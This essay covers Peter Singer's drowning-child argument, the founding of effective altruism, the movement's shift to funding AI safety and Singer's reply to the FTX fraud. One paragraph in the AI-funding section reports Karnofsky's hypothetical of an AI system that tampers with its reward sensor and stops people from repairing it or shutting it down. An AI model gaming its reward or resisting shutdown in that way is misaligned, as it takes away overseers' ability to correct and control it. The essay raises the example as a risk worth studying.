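# Peter Singer's influence on effective altruism and its turn toward AI risk

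## The drowning child argument and the founding of effective altruism

Peter Singer (born 1946) is an Australian moral philosopher who taught at Princeton University for 25 years. He is best known for his work on the treatment of animals and on the duties of people in rich countries towards people in extreme poverty. His argument about poverty helped inspire effective altruism, a movement based on the idea of using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible with one's money or career. The movement later became a major funder of AI safety, which is research and policy work aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm.

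Singer is a utilitarian, which means he holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. On this view, a stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's, and since only results count, there is no deep moral difference between causing a death and allowing one that could easily have been prevented. Singer says in *About Me* that he now leans towards hedonistic utilitarianism, which defines well-being in terms of pleasure and suffering. But his argument about poverty does not depend on utilitarianism, and he wrote it for non-utilitarians as well.

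### The argument of 1972

Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* during an emergency in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, but donors had given £65 million in total. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the Concorde airliner's development costs had passed £275 million.

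Singer begins by assuming that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He does not defend this assumption, and tells those who disagree that they need not read further. The rest of his argument depends on the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything "of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. He counts three things as such a sacrifice: causing something else comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. Because the list includes acts that are wrong in themselves, non-utilitarians can accept the principle too. For example, it would not require someone who thinks theft is wrong whatever its results to steal for famine relief.

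Singer applies the principle to a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The person ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant beside the child's death. In later retellings the rescuer ruins an expensive pair of shoes, a loss that is easier to compare with a donation. Almost everyone agrees that the person should save the child, but they could think so without accepting the principle, since a much narrower rule, such as a duty to rescue people one comes across, would also require the rescue. Singer's argument therefore depends on his next two claims.

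Singer holds that distance makes no moral difference, because anyone who accepts impartiality or equality cannot discount a person merely for being far away. We may be more likely to help a child we can see, but that is a fact about our psychology, not a moral reason to favor that child. He accepts that ignorance of distant needs was once a fair reason to help at home first, but thinks fast transport and relief workers on the spot have removed that reason.

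Singer also denies that a person's duty to help shrinks because others could help too. A bystander at the pond must still save the child even if other bystanders are doing nothing. Suppose that £5 from everyone in a donor's circumstances would be enough to care for all the refugees. Singer argues that the donor's duty would be limited to £5 only if everyone else actually gave that much. Since they will not, the donor can prevent more suffering by giving more.

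Singer adds the factual claim that donations to famine relief prevent such suffering and death, and concludes that people in affluent countries ought to give away money they now spend on things they do not need. He explicitly says that failing to give is wrong, not merely ungenerous, and that the usual line between duty and charity is in the wrong place.

### What the duty demands

Singer states the principle in a strong version and a weak one, which he calls "moderate." The two would require very different amounts of giving from the same household. Suppose an American household earns $80,000 a year and saving a child's life costs about $5,000, the figure that William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, gave in a podcast conversation with Singer.

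The weak version requires us to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. The household looks for spending that even it considers unimportant, such as clothes it buys only for fashion. If this comes to $10,000 a year, it ought to give that amount, which is enough to save two children. It need not give more, so it can keep paying for its own children's music lessons.

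The strong version would require the household to give up music lessons, because they matter less than a child's life, and then the spare bedroom and the holidays, until a further gift would cause the household as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer accepted in 1972 that this would leave the giver close to the material circumstances of a Bengali refugee. He acknowledged that people who wear themselves out help less than they might, and by the same reasoning the household could presumably keep the car that gets its earners to work. He still thought the strong version was correct, and offered the weak one only to show that even a less demanding principle would require a great change in how people live.

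The weak principle proved easier to escape than Singer had hoped. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out that "moral significance" needs defining, and that someone could hold, without obvious irrationality, that being fashionably dressed is morally significant. Singer granted the point in a later postscript, which the pledge organisation Giving What We Can reprints in *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. He wrote that most people do spend considerable sums on things that are insignificant by their own standards, but that the weak principle still makes the duty too easy to avoid. That leaves the strong principle, on which the two disagree more fundamentally. Arthur thought we may give extra weight to our own interests because they are ours, while Singer thinks this is contrary to the impartiality built into moral judgment. On Arthur's view, a person can accept a duty to rescue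 the drowning child and still spend money on music lessons.

The philosophers Liam Murphy and Kwame Anthony Appiah limit the duty in another way, arguing that each of us owes only a fair share. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009, revised 2019), Singer estimates that lifting almost everyone out of extreme poverty would cost $130 billion a year, or $130 for each of the world's one billion affluent people. He then imagines ten children in the pond and ten adults beside it. Five adults pull out one child each, and the other five walk away. Murphy's view is that a rescuer who now refuses to save a second child has an "appalling character" but has done nothing wrong. Singer finds this incredible. He argues that the adults who left might as well be rocks, and nobody would let a child drown because of some rocks. The example seems to defeat a strict limit at one's fair share. It does less to show that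 the duty extends as far as the strong principle requires, because a second rescue still requires little sacrifice, and Singer concedes that fairness may carry some weight once the sacrifices grow large.

In practice, Singer asks for much less than his argument implies. The 2019 edition of the book proposes that financially comfortable people give roughly 5% of their income, on a scale that runs from 1% for American taxpayers with incomes between $40,000 and $81,000 to 50% for those above $53 million. Singer admits that this falls far short of the moral argument, but he distinguishes what a person ought to do from the standard it is best to advocate in public. He argues that if he urged everyone to give until they were nearly poor, few would listen and few people in need would benefit. He thinks people should be praised or blamed according to the public standard.

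Singer changed his mind somewhat. In 1972 he discussed the worry that people will ignore a moral code too far beyond their capacities, and judged the risk worth taking. But he had already remarked that this worry applies only to what we require of others, not to what we ought to do ourselves. His later scale for giving rests on that distinction, which lets him advocate a less demanding public standard without reducing what people ought to give. Singer and his wife give about a third of what they earn, and he does not claim that this is as much as he should give.

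### Whether aid works

There is a duty to donate only if the donation does good, and in 1972 Singer thought nobody disputed that something could be done about famine. He considered the objection that famine relief merely postpones starvation while populations grow, and answered that donors who believe this should pay for population control instead. In the postscript he went further, writing that we have no obligation to give aid unless it is likely to be effective, and that aid should be of whatever type works best.

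This makes the argument depend on evidence that hardly any donor has. A rescuer at the pond sees the child reach the bank, but someone who sends $100 to a charity cannot tell from the receipt whether the money prevented a death or paid for a programme that changes nothing. Doubt about a particular charity is then a good reason not to give to it, but not a reason to give nothing if a better one exists.

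Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had both worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find such charities. GiveWell studies what charities achieve with the money they receive and recommends a small number of them. In the 2019 edition, Singer uses its median estimate of $2,041 per death averted for a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. Some of the evidence about aid comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose who receives help and compare their results with those of people who did not receive it. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), Singer said he had just co-written a defence of such trials in work against poverty, partly in answer to the economist Angus Deaton.

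The research also changed the price in the thought experiment. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, recalls that the information available when he first compared the cost of saving a life to that of expensive shoes supported him, and that others have since investigated the cost much more thoroughly. Figures of $2,041 or $5,000 are far above the price of a pair of shoes. But the household with $10,000 of spending it does not care about can still save someone at either price, so the higher estimate reduces how many lives it can save without removing the duty.

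### From Oxford to a movement

For decades the essay had little practical effect. It appeared in an academic journal, and Singer says it reached a wider audience only through anthologies for ethics courses, where teachers often presented it as a puzzle. The psychologist Joshua Greene remembers a Harvard professor telling the class, in effect, that the argument was clearly wrong but that it was interesting to work out where it failed.

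Toby Ord, a graduate student in philosophy at Oxford, took Singer's argument as advice. He calculated how much he could give over an academic career if he kept living on roughly his student income, and found that the money would prevent eighty thousand people from going blind. In 2009 he founded Giving What We Can with help from MacAskill, then another Oxford graduate student. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income until they retire. A household earning $80,000 would give $8,000 a year, ten times the most it would give under Singer's scale. Giving What We Can credits the 1972 essay with inspiring both founders and reports that 11,189 people have taken the pledge.

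MacAskill told The Politic, in *An Interview with William MacAskill, Founding Member of Effective Altruism*, that he found the pond argument "incredibly compelling" and spent several years as a Cambridge undergraduate in moral conflict over it. He told Singer that he had believed since his teens that he had a duty to give far more, but had lacked the motivation. Volunteering made the gap between his beliefs and his life harder to bear, and so did meeting people who lived on £9,000 a year and had pledged to give away the rest. In his case the argument produced the belief, and other people's example got him to act. If others are motivated in the same way, a public pledge is a sensible way to encourage giving.

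Singer gave his account of the movement's founding in October 2026 in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, a reply to attacks on the movement by the Trump administration. He wrote that the drowning child thought experiment "helped inspire a group of Oxford students to found the effective altruism movement". As he remembers it, the students he had met almost two decades earlier were trying to answer a question and had no plan to start a movement. "Helped inspire" seems about right, given what Ord and MacAskill added themselves.

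Singer also founded a charity named after his 2009 book, The Life You Can Save, to promote giving to effective anti-poverty organisations. Volunteers ran it until Charlie Bresler, a former president of a clothing company, read the book in 2012. He and his wife Diana considered a large gift to the recommended charities, but gave $500,000 to build up Singer's organisation instead, and Bresler became its director. By Bresler's own estimate, in an afterword to the book's 2019 edition, the organisation had since moved nearly $12.5 million to charities after subtracting its costs, almost 25 times the original gift. He acknowledges that volunteers would have raised a small part of that anyway.

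### From a duty to help to the most good

The Breslers already accepted that they ought to help, and wanted to know which use of the $500,000 would help most. The drowning child example doesn't involve that kind of choice, because the rescuer has one child to save and one way to do it.

Singer's 1972 essay contains the beginnings of this. He concluded that we ought to be "preventing as much suffering as we can", and his answer about population control compared two means to one end. The Oxford group made such comparisons its main work and extended them to careers. In 2011 MacAskill's circle also set up 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work. Some chose well-paid careers in order to donate much of their income, which became known as earning to give. Matt Wage, a philosophy student at Princeton, turned down a graduate place at Oxford, went to Wall Street and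 was soon giving away a six-figure sum each year. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill wrote to colleagues in October 2011 that they needed a better word than "do-gooder" for people who lived like this, and they began pairing words such as "effective" and "rational" with "altruism".

MacAskill told Singer that a donation to one of the best charities can achieve hundreds of times more, and sometimes thousands of times more, than the same sum given to an average one. Even if the factor is only a hundred, someone who gives 1% of their income to the best charity does more good than someone on the same salary who gives 50% to an average one. By this reasoning, the choice of charity matters more than how much people are obliged to give, which Singer's critics had focused on for decades.

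People can have a duty to help without searching for the way to do the most good, or the reverse. Singer told Wiblin and colleagues about a woman who had befriended a poor family in Guatemala and was paying for their child's medical care. She had begun to wonder whether spending so much money on one child was the most effective thing she could do. Singer advised her to carry on, as something personal, but to give to something highly effective as well. The Giving What We Can pledge is an example of the reverse. Those who take it promise to give 10% of their income to whichever organisations can use it most effectively, but they do not declare that they are obliged to give anything.

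The pledge does not mention poverty either. An early follower recalls in the blog post *The sad decline of effective altruism* that Giving What We Can began with the idea of giving 10% to charities for the global poor. If the aim is to do the most good, there is no reason to fix the cause in advance, and effective altruists came to compare whole problems, a practice they call cause prioritisation. Singer makes such comparisons too. He notes that the Getty Museum paid at least $65 million for a Manet in 2014, which could have saved 31,847 children at $2,041 a life.

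Ranking causes in this way requires weighing quite different goods against each other, which nobody needs to do at the pond. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, attacks the movement on this point in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021). She sees effective altruism as an application of consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that define rightness as producing the best consequences, and she regards talk of doing the "most good" as confused. If she is right, the ranking of causes fails, but the child in the pond still has a claim on the passer-by. Singer accepts that the movement's aim presupposes that different improvements to the world can be compared, and thinks effective altruists tend towards consequentialism without being strictly committed to it.

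Nothing in the comparison limits it to human poverty or to the present. In 2015, Singer described effective altruists as caring about people and other sentient beings wherever and whenever they exist. He now counts helping other people, helping animals and making future catastrophes less likely as possible ways of doing the most good. His own donations go to organisations that help the poor and to reducing animal suffering.

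## How effective altruism came to fund AI safety

Some effective altruists who compared whole problems came to rank human extinction above malaria, and to see AI as its most likely cause. Their reasoning depends on three ideas that Singer did not use in 1972. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 100,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so on this measure it ranks above a grant that is certain to save 900.

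### From distant strangers to future people

The argument begins with Singer's claim that a child's suffering counts equally at ten yards and at ten thousand miles. If so, it should presumably count equally a hundred years from now. Suppose a company buries toxic waste that will leak in 2126 and poison a village. The villagers do not exist yet, but they will be as ill as anyone the company poisons today. Singer's 1972 premises support extending his claim to future people. He was writing about distance in space, but his reason was impartiality, which applies just as well to time. His answer about population control also took later famine victims into account.

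Singer's 1972 essay did not address the factual question of how many future people there could be. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a hundred years, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. Bostrom treats this as a low figure because it leaves out any settlement of space.

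Extinction would prevent those lives, which according to the argument would be an enormous loss. This claim goes well beyond Singer's 1972 essay. The essay assumed only that suffering and death are bad, and people who are never conceived neither suffer nor die.

Singer defended this step himself in "Preventing Human Extinction", an August 2013 article. He wrote it with Nick Beckstead, who had helped launch the Centre for Effective Altruism the year before, and Matt Wage, the former Princeton student who was earning to give on Wall Street. The three argue that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, which would be far worse than billions of painful deaths. They ask readers to imagine that the Toba supervolcano had wiped out humanity about 70,000 years ago. In their view, the suffering of the people it killed would have been trivial compared with the loss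 of the 100 billion lives that followed.

An obvious reply is that nobody is worse off for never having existed, so creating a person cannot benefit that person. Beckstead and colleagues answer with the case of a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will have several painful diseases and die very young. Conceiving then would clearly be bad for the child. They argue that if existence can harm people but never benefit them, having children would always seem wrong, since every child might have a miserable life and the chance of a good life could not offset that risk. They think it more sensible to accept that a good life benefits the person who has it.

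This may prove less than they need. A couple could think the good things in a child's likely life make up for the risk of bad ones, without thinking they have any reason to create the child for the child's own sake. On that view, having children is fine, but an empty future is no loss to the people who might have lived in it.

Another difficulty is that a theory ranking outcomes by total well-being must prefer a vast population with barely tolerable lives to a much smaller one with good lives, as Alice Crary objects in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026). Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone can avoid it by rejecting total well-being as the measure while still valuing happy future lives, but then it is less clear how much 10¹⁶ of them are worth. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes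 a different approach, which values humanity as something precious that already exists and ought to be conserved. This could make extinction very bad without counting unborn people, but it gives no figure to use in a calculation.

The 2013 article lists asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies", but does not name AI. In a chapter with the same title, the last in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Singer included a superintelligent machine hostile to humans among the possible causes of extinction, though he had doubts about making such risks the priority.

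An AI system could be dangerous without being hostile. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky gives the example of reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose the actions that earn the most "reward". In an Atari game the reward is the score, and the system learns to play well. A far more capable system outside the game might find that it can get more reward by tampering with the sensor that measures the reward, and by stopping people from repairing the sensor or shutting the system down. This would solve the problem its programmers had set, but not in a way they wanted.

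Finally, money has to be able to lower the risk. Singer had already accepted the general condition when he wrote that nobody is obliged to give aid unless it is likely to be effective. Beckstead and colleagues pointed out that people have tracked most large asteroids near Earth, cut nuclear stockpiles and set up disease surveillance, and inferred that further work could reduce the risk of extinction more. But they knew of no in-depth analysis comparing the possible strategies, and they left open how such work ranks against helping the global poor.

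### A worked example

The following comparison is only illustrative, but it shows how much depends on whether future people are counted. GiveWell reports that donors have given around $1.4 billion to its current top charities and expects those donations to save over 340,000 lives. At that rate, about $4,100 a life, $1 billion would save about 243,000 people.

Suppose a donor instead spends the $1 billion on preventing extinction, and counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Dividing 243,000 by 8 billion gives about 0.00003, so the money would match GiveWell's charities if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. A donor who gives no weight to unborn people could think this achievable and choose AI safety.

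If the donor counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a cut in risk of about 2.4 in 100 billion is enough. The threshold is even lower for anyone who expects a larger future. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Stefan Riedener equates a cut of a millionth of a percentage point with saving about a billion lives, ten times what Bostrom's figure implies. Riedener adds that some non-utilitarian views lead to similar conclusions.

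The GiveWell side of the comparison uses an average, and the next billion dollars would probably save fewer people, because donors fund the best opportunities first. But it has evidence that the other side lacks. In one large randomised trial, giving an antibiotic to whole communities reduced child deaths by roughly 14%. No trial can measure a change in the risk of extinction, let alone one of 2.4 in 100 billion. A donor who counts 10¹⁶ lives could justify almost any project by guessing that it helps slightly, and if it slightly hurt instead, the same arithmetic would make it a disaster. Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this field. He worried, for example, that publicity about AI risk could lead to inaccurate reporting and then to premature regulation.

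### The grants

In his May 2016 essay, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make risks from advanced AI a major funding priority that year. He had co-founded GiveWell and was leading Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy judged causes by how important they were, how neglected they were, and how much of the problem extra money or effort could solve, which it called tractability.

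Karnofsky thought AI risk was important partly because he saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected the results to be mostly good, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough that even a modest chance mattered. He also thought the problem was highly neglected, because few machine learning researchers worked on it and he knew of no large private funder apart from Elon Musk.

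His main reservation had long been that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. He changed his mind partly because he now took the 20-year possibility seriously, and partly because researchers had convinced him that there were already useful problems to work on. He still called the decision a bet, and it risked senior staff time more than money. Unlike GiveWell, Open Philanthropy was prepared to back work that might well fail.

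Some early grants were small. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project in California that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

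A second large funder, the Future Fund, appeared in February 2022, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, perhaps $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September. FTX collapsed in November amid fraud. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, but AI received less of the money than one might expect. In its June update, the Future Fund (2022) listed 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, compared with $30 million for work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes and $34 million for effective altruism itself.

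Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient reports committing $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, spent years on its global health work and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues believed. He now thinks that people who expected rapid AI progress predicted it much better than he did.

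Funding for global poverty has not fallen as a result. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, roughly what it expects to spend on AI safety. Its largest grant ever, made jointly with GiveWell, is $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient calls the increase a one-off surge. It is spending more now partly because it expects much more money for global health in future, and partly because it thinks that AI, if all goes well, could make the world so rich that there is less need for such giving later.

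Coefficient says it is also significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare, but it gives no comparable total. According to a discussion under *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, on the movement's online forum, Coefficient now features only selected grants, so outsiders cannot work out the exact split. The separate EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025) expected to give just over $6 million that year, so animals appear to receive far less than either AI safety or global health.

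### Drift or separate roots

Some critics think the movement attracted people with one cause and then turned them toward another. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* (2024) describes a movement that marketed evidence-based charities for the global poor and then promoted fear of AI. Some insiders have a related worry. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Its author fears they believe the movement's ideas served their purpose once they had identified the right problem. If so, they might see no reason to keep comparing AI with other causes, and would be slow to notice if it stopped being the best one.

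Crary thinks longtermism came before effective altruism, so she rejects the idea of a drift. On her account, longtermism grew out of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Bostrom joined a transhumanist email list as a graduate student, coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, and argued in 2003 that reducing such risks should be the top moral priority. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006, three years before he founded Giving What We Can. By 2009 Ord was also active on a blog run by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute concerned with machine intelligence and had used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post. MacAskill introduced the name "longtermism" only in 2017.

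These dates are good evidence that Ord knew the ideas early, but weaker evidence about why he founded Giving What We Can, which began by asking people to give to the global poor. Crary herself says that effective altruism "wasn't AI-oriented" at first. It seems most likely that the two concerns coexisted in a small group, and that the public programme started with poverty and moved towards AI as more of the group came to think AI mattered most. "Bait-and-switch" suggests concealment, which is hard to reconcile with Singer, Beckstead and Wage publicly arguing in a 2013 article that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. But someone who joined because of the drowning child argument could easily have missed that article, and might fairly feel that the movement had changed.

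### Ties to AI companies

In 2026 the Trump administration accused the movement of spreading AI "doom". Critics consider this accusation a distraction from growing public concern about AI, Emily Forlini reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Connor Williams makes the opposite criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), arguing that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Crary goes further and says that longtermism gives these companies a moral excuse, since it makes the harms they cause today look small beside a vast future.

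Much of the dispute concerns Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which went public on 19 November 2026. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called the company "basically an EA organization" and predicted that the listing would bring the movement billions of dollars. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is considered a key figure in the movement's early days but now denies any link. Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, counts many of Anthropic's newly rich employees as effective altruists or sympathisers, whether or not they admit it.

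People who hold AI shares lose money if regulation or a pause in development makes those shares fall, so they have a financial reason to prefer safety work that lets the companies continue developing AI. This does not prove that a donor with a large shareholding will be lenient with a company, and neither does a shared philosophy. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any shares it receives from its charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it keeps no financial interest in those companies. The policy does not cover its donors' own holdings, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy.

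## Singer's response to the FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and the donor behind the Future Fund, came to effective altruism through William MacAskill. *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2022) quotes the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel as saying that a lunch with MacAskill during college changed the course of Bankman-Fried's life. MacAskill told him about earning to give, which led him to trade on Wall Street, according to the Guardian's *Giving, good and the fallout of FTX* (2023). He later founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell cryptocurrencies.

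In November 2022, FTX suspended withdrawals and declared bankruptcy within days. Bankman-Fried had moved customers' deposits to Alameda while assuring them their money was safe. The trial judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison the next year. The Second Circuit rejected his appeal on 12 June 2026, in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. That week he applied for a presidential pardon, ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order. The government's response was due on 16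 November, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

### Earning to give and risk

For a while Bankman-Fried seemed to be the great success of earning to give. In October 2021 Forbes reported that he had made $22.5 billion before turning 30. 80,000 Hours interviewed him on its podcast as a positive example of an ambitious career, introducing him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. In November 2022 it added a note to the transcript: "To say the least, we no longer endorse that."

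Earning to give can make large financial risks look reasonable. Suppose a trader can have $1 million for certain, or a 20% chance of $10 million. A trader who plans to spend the money on themselves would probably take the certain million, because the first million improves a life far more than the next nine. But if the trader plans to give it all to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, the certain million would save 200 people, while the gamble would have a 20% chance of saving 2,000, or 400 on average.

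This reasoning weakens once a donor is rich enough to use up the best opportunities, since later dollars then save fewer people. It also applies only to the donor's own money, and FTX's customers had not agreed to any bet with theirs.

### Ends and means

Samuel wondered whether Bankman-Fried had reasoned that his plans for the money were benevolent enough to justify risking his customers' savings. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, described but did not endorse the harsher view that effective altruism is corrupt at its root because the utilitarianism behind it will sooner or later excuse "wicked means for the sake of noble-seeming ends". He linked to a hostile review of two of Singer's books.

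Singer (2022) replied that November in *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism?*, an article for Project Syndicate. He does not deny that utilitarians judge means by their ends, but argues that almost everyone sometimes does so. For example, today we honour people who hid Jews from the Nazis and lied when the Gestapo came to the door, even though Immanuel Kant held that you must not lie even to a would-be murderer who asks whether his victim is hiding in your house.

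In Singer's other example, no life is at stake. Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who founded the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, raised money from wealthy white donors who did not believe Black students could benefit from a college education. He let them think the institute taught only trades, farming and domestic service. When a student wrote to thank one donor for a scholarship that had let her study philosophy, politics and rhetoric, the donor was furious, and Washington pretended she had greatly exaggerated. Singer, who takes the story from research by Desmond Jagmohan, thinks the deception was justified because the students would otherwise have gone without that education.

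Singer calls Bankman-Fried's alleged deception "unnecessary and unjustified". The many successful financiers already ruined by unethical and illegal practices should have been warning enough. He adds that wise utilitarians know that "honesty is the best policy, and dishonesty is inherently risky". Bankman-Fried risked his own wealth, reputation and freedom, as well as the movement and the causes he might have supported.

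Singer's figures suggest why the deception was unnecessary, though he does not explain it himself. By June 2022 the Future Fund had distributed less than 1% of the wealth Bankman-Fried was believed to have, so on paper he could have given far more without using customers' deposits.

The charge against utilitarianism also assumes that Bankman-Fried took the money to do good. The appeals court wrote that he used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments, as Neumeister reports. He may have meant some of this spending to serve his altruistic plans, but the real estate makes it doubtful that all of it was meant that way.

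### Whether the reply condemns fraud

Singer objected that the fraud was unnecessary and that it was likely to end badly. Both objections could apply even to a fraud that happened to succeed. Some of FTX's investments, particularly its stake in Anthropic, became very valuable after the bankruptcy, and Molly White writes in her newsletter that they substantially helped to repay customers. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound. Singer could answer that taking the deposits was reckless at the time, whatever the investments were worth later.

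But suppose an accountant can take $1 million from a billionaire's forgotten account with no chance of discovery, and give it to the charity that saves a life for every $5,000. The money would save two hundred people. If the accountant has no other way to raise it, neither of Singer's objections applies, because the theft is necessary to save them and will not ruin anyone. Most people would still say that the money is not the accountant's to give. The law is similarly strict. The appeals court held that Bankman-Fried defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

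Singer's examples do not help much here. Lying to a Gestapo officer takes nothing from him that he had a right to. Washington's case is closer to fraud, since he raised money by misleading people, but his donors had chosen to give to the institute and their money educated its students. FTX's customers had not given their money to anyone. A person could accept both deceptions and still reject the accountant's theft on the ground that people have a right to their property. Singer's article does not appeal to such a right, and a utilitarian can value such a right only for its results.

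MacAskill, by contrast, wrote on Twitter that the movement had for years emphasised "integrity, honesty, and the respect of common-sense moral constraints", and that Bankman-Fried had not listened if he had misused customer funds. The statement is quoted by the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University. Philosophers usually take a moral constraint to forbid some acts even when they would do more good. MacAskill's appeal to constraints answers Douthat's charge more directly than Singer's response does, but a strict utilitarian can accept constraints only as useful rules.

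There is a good utilitarian case for such rules. According to Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, Holden Karnofsky has voiced a mild concern that utilitarianism could make effective altruists less trustworthy. If customers know an exchange's owner would take their deposits whenever that seemed to do more good than harm, they have a reason to keep their money elsewhere. An owner who wants to do good with the business therefore needs to be someone who reliably leaves deposits alone.

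Singer came closer to this view in May 2023, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, titled *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*. He said that people who cannot be sure which act has the best outcome should sometimes follow rules of thumb. He thought Bankman-Fried had erred by being "too confident that he could get things right" and not following basic rules such as "Don't steal your clients' money". This is a better reply than the one in the article because it also applies to the accountant. The accountant may be sure that nobody will find out, but so, presumably, were many of the ruined financiers.

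Singer also told Cowen that whether to follow rules depends on how confident you are in your own ability. That seems to exempt the people who most need rules, such as Bankman-Fried, who was very confident. A rule against stealing deposits protects customers only if the exchange's owner follows it even when certain that breaking it would help.

Singer does not treat honesty as absolute either. He told Cowen that "Secrecy in Consequentialism", a paper he wrote with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, is about acts, such as a lie, that might be right but would be bad if they became publicly known. He seems to think that a perfectly safe and beneficial theft could be right in principle, but that people should almost never believe they have found one. By this standard, what Bankman-Fried did was clearly wrong, but the standard will not satisfy someone who thinks that stealing from customers is wrong whatever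 the results.

### Double or nothing

Cowen also asked Singer about a gamble that Cowen had put to Bankman-Fried in January 2022, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The gamble has a 51% chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making our own Earth disappear. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning that only its expected value matters. *Fermi paradox and the St Petersburg paradox*, a post on an effective altruism website, reproduces the exchange. Bankman-Fried's one caveat was that the two Earths must not interact, since people from the first might otherwise have settled the second anyway. Cowen told Singer that Bankman-Fried had said he would keep playing, double or nothing.

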